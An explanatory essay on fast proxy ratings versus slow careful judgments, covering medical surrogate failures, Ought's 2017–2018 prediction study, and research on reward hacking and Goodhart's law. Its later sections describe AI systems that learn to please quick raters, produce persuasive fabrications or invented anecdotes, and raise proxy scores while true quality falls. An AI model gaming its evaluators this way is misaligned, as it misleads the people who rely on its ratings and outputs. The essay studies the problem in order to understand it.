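Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should not change our forecast of the outcome. Prentice also required that any treatment effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome, which rules out effects that cancel each other.

For fast labels, *S* is the quick rating, *T* is the slow judgment and *Z* is whatever produced the thing people are rating. Suppose one group of lecturers takes a course in public speaking and another does not. Among lectures with the same 30-second rating, those from the trained group may well be less accurate, because polish raised their ratings. If so, *Z* still helps predict *T* after we know *S*, and the quick rating is not a valid replacement for careful evaluation, even if the two are strongly correlated among lecturers who never took the course.

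### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, some people have extra, irregular beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. According to Fleming and DeMets, these beats were associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats very well, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for people with life-threatening or severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs or a third, moricizine, although no trial had shown that any of them saved lives. According to the US National Institutes of Health, many doctors thought the benefit so obvious that giving some patients a placebo would be unethical.

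CAST went ahead anyway. It randomly assigned heart attack survivors to a drug or a placebo, and it included only people whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the surrogate had improved as doctors wanted. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

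If the irregular beats had captured the drugs' whole effect on survival, suppressing them should have reduced deaths. The drugs must have done harm in some other way, and Fleming and Powers use CAST as a classic case of such "off-target" effects. No number of heart recordings would have exposed the problem, because the recordings accurately showed that irregular beats had declined. Researchers had to count deaths, a slow and expensive measurement, to discover the harm.

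The same surrogate can be sound for one treatment and misleading for another, as the history of cholesterol drugs suggests. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, a different drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. A doctor who looked only at cholesterol would have expected both the earlier treatments and simvastatin to save lives. Similarly, a quick rating that works well for comparing human lecturers might fail for lectures written by a machine that has learned to please quick raters.

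Slow evidence, such as the result of CAST, is also evidence about particular cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied that result too broadly, to heart conditions that the trial had not studied.

Prentice's condition is hard to check. The checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation* (Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) applied them to a trial of an Alzheimer's drug and found that reasonable changes to the analysis altered the width of the confidence intervals by a factor of up to 17. Statisticians now often pool many trials instead, which Weir and Taylor say gives two separate measures. One is whether the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual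 patients, and the other is whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome.

The equivalent for fast labels would be to collect both quick ratings and slow judgments of many systems, then check whether the systems that gain most on the quick rating also gain most on the slow judgment. Agreement between the two kinds of rating on many lectures from a single source would not show this.

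### Hard and unusual cases

Any of these checks can miss failures on hard questions if it reports only an average. Suppose 5% of questions are hard. One model gets 98% of the ordinary questions right and 40% of the hard ones, while another gets 95% right on both. Both score about 95% on a random test set, but the first does worse than a coin toss on the hard questions, where people most need help.

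Testing the hard questions separately takes a lot of slow judgments. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 hard questions, enough to estimate the first model's accuracy on them to within about 14 percentage points. A sample of 100 would include only about five, too few for a useful estimate. Small samples can also miss rarer errors entirely. If a kind of error doesn't appear in 100 random checks, it could still affect up to about 3% of cases.

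Workers in the rapid labelling experiment did well on average, but their mistakes were uneven. Of the images they failed to spot, 72% were atypical examples of their category. Krishna and colleagues warn that a dataset of dogs built this way would tend to include Labradors and miss otterhounds. Workers also caught only 31% of cases when asked to press the key if an image did not contain a dog, compared with 94% when spotting dogs. People can recognise a dog at a glance, but they have to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one, and the researchers had to slow the stream from a tenth of a second to half a second per image to reach 90%.

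The people who supply the slow judgments can also struggle with hard cases. In the news study, the crowd ranked true articles above the others 90–92% of the time on the 102 articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, but only 74–78% of the time on the 105 where they did not. Some of that drop comes from crowd error, and some from the lack of a clear answer to match. A platform could not set the disputed articles aside, because it would not know which ones they were until several fact-checkers had finished.

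How researchers draw the test set also affects what a good score shows. Evans and colleagues drew theirs at random from the whole dataset, so the same people and questions could appear in both training and testing. An algorithm predicting Alice's slow judgment of a claim might already have been trained on Bob's slow judgment of it. A good score would then show that the algorithm could fill in missing judgments on questions that other people had already considered, but not how well it would do on a new claim that nobody had judged. Evans and colleagues accepted that a model relying only on other people's answers could not predict judgments of such a claim.

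They also worried about inputs chosen to fool the algorithm. A random sample of past questions contains few of these, because people start writing them only once there is an algorithm they have a reason to fool.

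## The 2017–2018 attempt to predict slow judgments

Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) set out to fill the three-way table of questions, people and times with real answers, then test how well machine learning could predict the slow ones. They had to collect the data themselves because, as Evans and colleagues point out, existing datasets of film reviews, court verdicts and referees' scores for academic papers contained many slow judgments but not the same person's fast judgment of the same item. These datasets also didn't record effort, so there was no way to tell whether a referee had spent ten minutes on a paper or two hours.

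### Fermi and Politifact

In the Fermi task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. Some questions were simple, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. Others combined unrelated quantities, like the question about quarters and the area of Canada. In another of these, people judged whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1:45, is less than 15 million.

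In the Politifact task, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could use a search engine to check it. In one statement, Rob Portman said, "Since the stimulus package was passed, Ohio has lost over 100,000 more jobs." In another, Mark Zaccaria accused James Langevin of voting to spend $3 billion on a jet engine that nobody wanted. The researchers took PolitiFact's published verdict as the correct answer. In both tasks, people answered with a probability and tried to minimize their squared error against the correct answer.

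Evans and colleagues wanted tasks that were AI-complete in their general form, because the judgments they ultimately cared about are AI-complete too. They also wanted tasks where quick guesses would help predict later ones, and where people could make progress by breaking a problem into parts (Fermi) or finding evidence (Politifact). They chose questions with known answers so they could check whether extra time made people more accurate.

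### The pilot

The team first tried both tasks on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Evans reported the results in the 2017 talk. Each task had 500 questions, half of them true. According to a draft paper reproduced in the slides, the team recruited 250 workers per task and screened out those who failed a standard reasoning test, though the figure on another slide is only about 150 judges for Politifact. Workers received base pay plus a bonus that depended on their squared error.

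Each worker answered the same question four times. On Fermi questions the cumulative limits were 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds, and on Politifact they were 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds. Accuracy here means how often an answer fell on the correct side of 50%:

| Task | Base rate | Quickest judgments | Slowest judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 51% | 59% | 79% |
| Politifact | 52% | 56% | 65% |

The quickest judgments were therefore a little better than chance, and extra time helped much more on Fermi questions than on political claims. These figures probably overstate the average worker's accuracy. After ten questions, the team invited workers to continue only if they had been right at least 70% of the time, so better performers contributed more of the answers.

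Workers seldom moved from one side of 50% to the other. On Politifact questions, they did so 12% of the time in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. On Fermi questions, the figures for the same periods were 13%, 13% and 6%. Their confidence changed much more. Most of the first answers to Fermi questions were 50%, while most of the last ones were 0% or 100%.

Because of this growth in confidence, squared error on Politifact tended to rise as people got more time, even though they were right more often. Suppose a worker is right 56% of the time and always gives 60% to the side they favour. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for someone who always says 50%. If research makes the worker right 65% of the time but 90% confident, the error rises to 0.29. Even the most accurate fifth of workers stopped improving on Politifact after about 200 seconds. On Fermi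 questions, squared error fell only for the more accurate workers.

The anytime idea did badly on the task that involved research. A few minutes with a search engine made people more certain but did not improve their probabilities. Most workers also stopped well before the time limit, so raising the limit alone would probably not have led to much more deliberation.

### Splitting a fixed budget

The pilot also tested how to divide a fixed number of hours of human work between quick and slower judgments. In one arrangement, the team collected 9.8 quick judgments for every slower one. In the other, the ratio was only 2.3, which left more time for people to calculate or search. The team trained simple models on each mixture and measured how well they predicted the correct answer. Evans concluded that giving people time for research and calculation helped the models. If so, the quickest labels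 are not always the best use of the hours, though 500 questions per task is a small basis for choosing a ratio.

The models in this test predicted the answer to the Fermi calculation or PolitiFact's verdict, and the team counted each label as seven minutes of work. PolitiFact's verdicts were fully slow judgments, but they came from different people than the quick guesses the models used. In the main study, the team switched to predicting each participant's own last answer. This fit Evans's definition of the target as Alice's own verdict, but it meant the slowest judgment in the task took only minutes.

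### ThinkAgain and the main dataset

For the main study, the team replaced paid workers with volunteers recruited through social media. It had struggled to find a payment scheme that would stop Mechanical Turk workers from answering 50% to everything without tempting them to look up the Fermi answers. The volunteers used a web app called ThinkAgain, which required no sign-up. Ought offered them feedback on their accuracy and calibration in return.

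In ThinkAgain's third game, machine learning researchers rated how useful a paper was for their own work. It was the only game about preferences, but too few volunteers played it for the team to use the data.

A Fermi player had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 seconds to revise it (the medium answer), and another 180 for the slow answer. The Politifact periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A slow answer could take up to four and a quarter minutes in total on Fermi and eight minutes on Politifact. Players could finish early, and some "slow" answers to very easy or very hard questions took 30 seconds or less.

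More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments. The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. Each person's answer to a question counts as three judgments, so on average only 2.6 people answered each Fermi question and 1.5 judged each Politifact statement. The median participant answered five questions per task. Collaborative filtering needs many people to have judged the same items, but many Politifact statements must have had just one judge.

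### Hiding the slow answers

Everyone who gave a fast answer had also given a slow one, so the researchers made slow answers scarce by "masking", or deleting, some of the training data. Light masking deleted the slow answer for 90% of question-and-person pairs, and the medium answer as well for 60%. Heavy masking deleted the slow answer for 97% and the medium answer for 90%, which left fewer than 200 slow answers for Fermi and about 80 at most for Politifact.

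Before this masking, they deleted data that would have made the test too easy. If an algorithm had to predict Alice's slow answer to a question, it never saw her medium answer to it, and it saw her fast answer only 20% of the time. So in most test cases, the algorithms had to rely on other people's answers to the question and Alice's answers to other questions. The test is therefore less informative than one might expect about how well Alice's first guess predicts her final one.

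### The algorithms

Evans and colleagues tried several standard methods, including two from collaborative filtering. *K*-nearest neighbours (KNN) predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who answered other questions similarly. Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes each person and each question by a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining the two lists reproduces the known answers. Neither method accounts for time, so the researchers treated one person's answers after 15 seconds and after four minutes as if they came from two different people.

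Neural collaborative filtering also learns a description of each person and question, but uses a neural network to predict the sequence of fast, medium and slow answers from them. A second version forces the predicted answers to change linearly over time. The last method, hierarchical Bayesian linear regression, pools everyone's answers to a question and fits a line through them over time. It ignores the wording of the question and who gave which answer.

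For comparison, the researchers added three simple rules. One always predicts 50%. "Clairvoyant" has access to the correct answer and predicts that everybody will give it with complete confidence. "Clairvoyant Mean" also has access to the correct answer, but predicts the average probability people assign to true statements if the statement is true, and to false statements if it is false. If people gave true statements 70% on average, it would predict 70% for every true statement.

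The table shows each method's mean squared error in predicting slow answers, where lower is better:

| Method | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| KNN | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
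| Neural | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

### How little room there was

On Politifact, the best algorithm cut the squared error of always guessing 50% by only a tenth, from 0.137 to 0.123. In square-root terms, the typical error fell from 37 percentage points to 35. On Fermi questions, the best algorithm was typically off by about 31 points. The researchers had expected the neural networks to do well, but on Fermi questions the networks hardly improved on always guessing 50%, and the linear one did worse with masking.

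Knowing the truth would not have helped much more. Clairvoyant Mean had the correct answer to every question, yet its typical error was 33 points on both tasks. The plain Clairvoyant rule did far worse than always guessing 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes. If a statement is true and Alice's final answer is 55%, a prediction of 100% misses by 45 points, while a prediction of 50% misses by five. So an algorithm could become excellent at checking facts and still be poor at predicting what these people would say after a few minutes.

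On unmasked Fermi data, SVD and hierarchical regression both beat Clairvoyant Mean even though they had no access to the correct answers, so Clairvoyant Mean is not an upper limit on accuracy. Both methods used other people's responses to a question, which helped distinguish easy questions from confusing ones, while Clairvoyant Mean gave the same forecast for every true statement. A method that used both the correct answers and other people's responses might have beaten all three. Part of the remaining error must come from people's inconsistency, which no algorithm can predict. The researchers could have estimated that part by asking the same people some of the questions again weeks later.

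The masking results give the original idea a little support. On Fermi, the best error rose from 0.098 with all the slow answers to 0.112 under heavy masking, which left only 3% of them, so the algorithms kept about two-thirds of their advantage over guessing 50%. On Politifact, it rose only from 0.123 to 0.127. But the fast and slow labels were often nearly the same, so the fast ones were bound to be good substitutes in those cases.

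### What went wrong

Evans and colleagues blamed the dataset more than the algorithms. Slow answers were significantly more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. One reason may be that some of the sample questions gain little from extra thought. Moscow has more than ten million people, so its population times the angle on the clock exceeds 15 million whenever the angle is two degrees or more, and anyone who notices this can answer at once. In the London to Amsterdam question, 371 miles is so close to the real distance that four minutes of thought won't help much without a map. The researchers proposed choosing tasks that need more thinking and research, and where each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly. Otherwise, they noted, people won't want to do the work unless they are paid well.

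Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise. To test for differences in skill, the researchers ranked participants by their accuracy on half of the Fermi data, then checked their accuracy on the other half. They couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. Collaborative filtering can't help if people differ only by luck. The researchers proposed collecting far more answers per person, adding practice questions and removing ambiguous ones.

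The answers carried little information. People could choose from 20 probabilities, but they answered many easy questions with 95–100% confidence and many hard ones with 50–55%. For true statements, most slow answers fell between 60% and 100%. Evans and colleagues suggested asking for richer answers, such as a score, a choice among many categories or a written review. They also recommended questions without a correct answer, such as whether a reader learned anything from a book. These changes would make the answers more informative but harder to predict.

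Finally, the algorithms couldn't make use of the wording of the questions. The questions varied greatly in difficulty, but there were fewer than 2,500 for each task, and recognising a hard question takes knowledge of language and of the world. The researchers tried several language models, but these overfitted, meaning that they learned chance features of the small dataset instead of general patterns. One possible remedy was to use a dataset of millions of questions, mostly with fast labels, though the researchers acknowledged that it remained to be seen how well this would work for predicting slow judgments. Another was to choose a task that suited the language models of the time, such as judging the sentiment of a text.

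Two members of the team, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, tried to make the algorithms' predictions themselves. In its July progress update, Ought (2018) reports that they found it very difficult and did about as well as simple models. This is some evidence that the algorithms weren't missing a pattern that any person could see. The evidence comes from only two people, though, and both knew the project well.

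The answers to the Politifact questions were also not slow by the standard that motivated the project. Eight minutes of searching is closer to a fast label than to the five hours Ought had in mind. The Fermi answers can more reasonably be called slow, since people who aren't allowed to look anything up can run out of ideas within four minutes. The weak results therefore provide little evidence about predicting a verdict like PolitiFact's on Romney. Fast and slow judgments could differ much more after hours of research, which would leave more to predict but could also make prediction much harder.

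Ought judged that the project had produced relatively little scientific gain for the work it took, which included about 400 hours from its co-leader Andreas Stuhlmüller. Ought still thought the problem was important, but decided to wait until it could use data from another project, Factored Cognition, which split hard questions into small pieces for different people to answer. Fermi and Politifact judgments had been stand-ins for that kind of data, and Ought worried that lessons from them wouldn't apply to it. By the end of the year, according to Ought (2018), its research was concentrated on Factored Cognition.

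### Later datasets

The team published its data, its models and a script that generates new Fermi questions. Few people seem to have used them, and Ought's GitHub page for them has ten stars. Other researchers have since collected fast and slow answers for their own purposes.

The larger collection, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), is a reading test. Hired writers composed multiple-choice questions about articles and stories of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. For each question, five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. At least three others read the whole text and answered without a time limit. Most of the hurried readers chose a wrong answer on half of the 6,737 questions in the final set. When the researchers gave a sample of the questions to new unhurried readers, the majority answer was correct 93.5% of the time.

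Evans and colleagues had wanted a large gap like this between fast and slow judgments. Pang and colleagues got it partly by paying writers a bonus for questions that only careful readers could answer. But the hurried and careful readers were different people, so the data can't show how anyone's judgment changed. The careful readers also spent less than an hour on a text with 20 questions, or about three minutes per question.

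In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) did collect fast and slow judgments from the same people, but on a much smaller scale. Their 60 participants judged how likely a conclusion was, given a premise such as a description of a crime suspect. The first time, they had to solve a riddle between reading the premise and seeing the conclusion, and then answer quickly. The second time, they saw both together and had two minutes to answer and write down their reasons. Each of the 45 items received 30 fast and 30 slow answers. On average, an item's slow answers resembled its fast ones, but people chose "more likely to be true" 11 percentage points less often after reflection.

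The researchers then used language models to predict how the answers to each item would divide among six options. They prompted the models to adopt various personalities and weighted the results to match the human answers, which worked better than asking the models directly. However, they predicted the fast and slow answers separately and left predicting one from the other to future work.

### What today's language models change

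Understanding the question is largely no longer an obstacle. A current model can read any of the 2018 questions, supply the general knowledge and do the arithmetic without first needing millions of labelled examples. It can also search for evidence about a political claim. A model given both the true answer and a few people's fast labels would start with the combined information of Clairvoyant Mean and hierarchical regression. It might also detect that the Moscow question is easier than it looks, which neither method could do.

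Anyone could test this on the published data, but PolitiFact's verdicts and the dataset are both online, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Nighojkar and colleagues wrote new items to avoid this problem, after ChatGPT explained a famous puzzle and the mistake people usually make on it. A fair test would need recent claims and new participants.

Predicting how one person differs from another is still hard. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", language models that receive a real person's answers to more than 500 questions and then answer new questions as that person. Across 164 measures in 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for models given just 14 demographic facts about each person. But the twins' answers were not significantly closer,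 on average, to the real people's answers than the demographic models' answers were.

Evans and colleagues proposed collecting more answers per person as one remedy, and these twins had a hundred times as many as the median ThinkAgain player gave. More answers evidently aren't enough with this method, which puts them in the model's prompt instead of training the model on them. Most of the questions also concerned attitudes and choices rather than careful research, so we can't assume the result holds for slow judgments.

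Current models also have trouble reproducing how people's views change through discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) studied a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, in which a panel of citizens considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors and answered surveys along the way. The researchers built simulated citizens from 498 real respondents' answers to the first survey. The simulated panel didn't match the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

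In simulated debates on other policy questions, 35–50% of the artificial citizens changed sides. But with five of the six models tested, the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each participant could see only its own remarks, so much of the change evidently didn't depend on hearing anyone else's arguments. These models weren't trained on records of real people deliberating, and such training might help.

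Very few such records exist for judgments that take hours, because language models have not made those judgments any cheaper to collect. Writing and checking the questions in *QuALITY* cost $9.10 per question, even though each answer took only a few minutes of careful reading. A model can research a claim overnight and produce a well-argued verdict, but finding out whether Alice would have reached the same verdict still means paying her for her five hours.

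## Why optimising for fast labels works at first and then fails

A developer who trains a system only to earn good fast labels risks the divergence that Evans predicted, in which the fast labels keep rising while the slow judgments stall or fall. Evans's slides state the prediction in one line. A fuller argument has four premises:

1. Among ordinary outputs, those with better fast labels tend to receive better slow judgments.
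2. Optimisation moves a system away from ordinary outputs.
3. Some ways of raising the fast label do nothing for the slow judgment or make it worse.
4. Past some point, these are the cheapest ways left to raise the fast label.

If all four are true, a system improves by both measures for a while and then only by the fast one.

### Objections and replies

The correlation between fast labels and slow judgments might be missing from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality can change as a system optimises a proxy: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If quality falls from the start, there is no early success, and a few slow judgments would soon expose the problem. The argument matters most where the correlation is real, because early success gives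 people a reason to continue. Such correlations are common because the two labels often share a cause. For example, a lecturer who prepares carefully usually checks more facts and speaks more clearly.

Optimisation can also make unusual outputs common, even when it only selects among a system's answers. In best-of-*N* selection, a system produces *N* answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top scorer. The system never changes, so it could have given the winning answer anyway. But as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*, when *N* is 64, about half the answers the user sees come from the system's top-scoring 1%, which the user would otherwise see once in a hundred tries. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the system and can lead it to answers it practically never gave before. The textbook *Reinforcement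 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a very strong optimiser that extracts all the reward it can.

Careful design is unlikely to remove every way of raising the fast label at the expense of the slow judgment. Skalse and colleagues (2022) called two reward functions unhackable if no change in behaviour raises one while lowering the other. According to the summary of their result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), two unhackable functions must rank all behaviours in the same order, except in trivial cases such as a reward that never varies. A 30-second rating will hardly ever rank everything a system could do in the same order as a judgment made after a week of study. The theorem establishes only that a harmful change exists. A weak optimiser may never find it, but a stronger one is more likely to. *Toward Alignment Scaling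 Laws* (2026) cites experiments in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

The claim about effort is the hardest to establish. A system can get higher fast labels by doing better work, and optimisation will favour better work as long as that is the easiest way to please raters. But improving the work usually brings diminishing returns. Once the obvious errors in a lecture are gone, the next one takes longer to find and quick raters probably wouldn't have noticed it, while a smoother delivery still earns a higher mark.

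*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of how a small mistake in the reward can make the wrong behaviour score highest. An agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in a state that earns little. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of the goal reward for being at a useful step on the way, the agent earns most by staying at that step and never reaching the goal. The example is artificial and depends on the long wait. Whether optimising a particular fast label produces the wrong behaviour depends on how the label and the slow judgment each change across the behaviours available to the system.

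### An example with limited effort

Suppose a system prepares lectures and has ten units of effort to divide between checking facts (*c*) and presentation (*p*), so that *c* + *p* ≤ 10. Quick raters mostly notice presentation, while careful judges mostly care about accuracy:

fast score = √*c* + 3√*p*

slow score = 3√*c* + √*p*

The square roots give both activities diminishing returns. Neither activity is bad in itself, since more of either raises both scores.

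The system starts with one unit each of presentation and checking, which gives 4 on both scores. Training then follows the gradient of the fast score, so it adds effort in the proportions that raise that score most steeply. At the start, it adds three times as much presentation as checking.

| Stage | Checking | Presentation | Fast score | Slow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
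| Half the effort in use | 1.9 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| All the effort in use | 3.4 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Effort shifting to presentation | 2 | 8 | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| Highest possible fast score | 1 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

Both scores rise until the system has used all its available effort, even though it is already neglecting accuracy. After that, it can improve its presentation only by checking less, which raises the fast score by another 0.5 points but lowers the slow score by 2.1. The trade-off is worse near the highest fast score, where shifting more effort from checking to presentation barely changes the fast score but lowers the slow score by about 1.3 points per unit of effort.

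The example also shows how a real correlation can mislead. The two scores tend to rise together across lectures that took different amounts of total effort, but among lectures that all took ten units, they move in opposite directions between the fast optimum and the slow one (*c* = 9 and *p* = 1, with scores of 6 and 10). A dataset of ordinary lectures, few of which used all the available effort, would show the correlation but little sign of the trade-off.

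The slow score ends at 6, still better than the 4 it started from. A customer who had careful judges compare only the finished system with the untrained one would call the training a success and not learn that the system had been much better halfway through.

### Gaussian noise and rare, large errors

A fast label can be very inaccurate without causing any fall. Suppose it equals the slow score plus independent noise, and both follow the normal (Gaussian) distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for what to expect. If *X* is the slow score, *Z* is the noise and the fast label is *x*, then

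E[*X* | *X* + *Z* = *x*] = E[*X*] + (*x* − E[*X*] − E[*Z*]) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If the noise has the same variance as the slow score, the last fraction is one half, so the slow score gains half as much as the fast label. Measured in standard deviations of the slow score, the output with the highest fast label out of 100 will have a fast label about 3.5 above average and a slow score about 1.8 above average. Choosing by slow score instead would have raised the slow score by 2.5.

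Khalaf and colleagues compare this disappointment to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Even so, the average slow score still rises slightly with more selection, and is 2.7 units above the mean for the best of 10,000 outputs. The lecture example was different because the system could increase the error by working on presentation.

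The outcome changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Very large errors are then more common than under a normal distribution, and an extremely high fast label is more likely to come from an enormous error than from exceptional quality.

For a crude version of this, keep the Gaussian noise but let one output in 1,000 fool the raters completely. It gets the highest fast label of all, while its slow score is only average. The table shows the average gain in slow score from best-of-*N* selection:

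| *N* | Gaussian noise only | With one output in 1,000 that fools raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With ten candidates, the misleading outputs hardly matter. With 1,000, at least one is present 63% of the time, and with 10,000, one is almost always present and is selected, which removes all the benefit of selection. If the misleading outputs were worse than average, as persuasive fabrications might be, the slow score would be lower than if the developer had picked an output at random.

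*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, the average quality of outputs labelled above a threshold returns to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. Gui and colleagues consider quality with an upper limit. Selection then approaches the best possible output if the errors are Gaussian, but plateaus if their tails shrink exponentially. Even with Gaussian errors, selection can do worse than random choice if the labels are noisiest for the worst outputs, because the highest labels then go mostly to bad outputs with large positive errors.

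These results refine Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. In the Gaussian case, if quality varies more than the error, the correlation between measure and goal vanishes among the top-scoring outputs but the goal keeps improving, so a vanishing correlation there does not prove harm. They also construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality and optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

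### Objectives that leave something out

In the lecture example, quick raters gave accuracy too little weight but did not ignore it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit something entirely. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources rule out some combinations. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to increase the objective's value.

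If this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. Suppose the quick raters cared only about presentation, so that the fast score was 3√*p*. The system would stop checking, and the slow score would end at √10, or about 3.2, lower than at the start.

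Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Some kinds of diminishing returns guarantee this. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, whichever attributes the objective includes, optimising it eventually takes the person's utility below any given level. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, there is an incomplete objective that the robot can maximise while repeatedly returning the person to a certain level of utility.

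The lecture example does not meet the condition about falling far enough, because effort on checking cannot go below zero. A real lecture could be worse than an unchecked one, though, if the system learned to invent anecdotes because they held people's attention.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community well-being. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality, the two easiest to measure, in the objective. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that this difficulty is closely related to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for someone whose actions are only partly visible.

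The robot optimises forever and nobody corrects its objective, whereas companies revise their products all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps updating the objective can obtain steady gains, provided that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. But the person in their model sees the true state of the world at each update, and someone who sees only fast labels doesn't know what to correct.

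### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

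They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a system's distribution of outputs has moved from where it began. For best-of-*N* it equals log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 3.6 when *N* is 100. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

best-of-*N*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

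Here α determines the early gains and β determines how strongly further optimisation bends the curve down. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the reinforcement learning curve at log *d* = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*N* peaks at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. Halving β moves the peak to *d* = 5, or about 200 billion candidates, far more than anyone would generate. A moderate improvement in the proxy can therefore be enough to avoid the decline in practice.

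Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, worked like early stopping, in that it halted training sooner but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

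Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Independent Gaussian noise cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would have kept rising under such noise.

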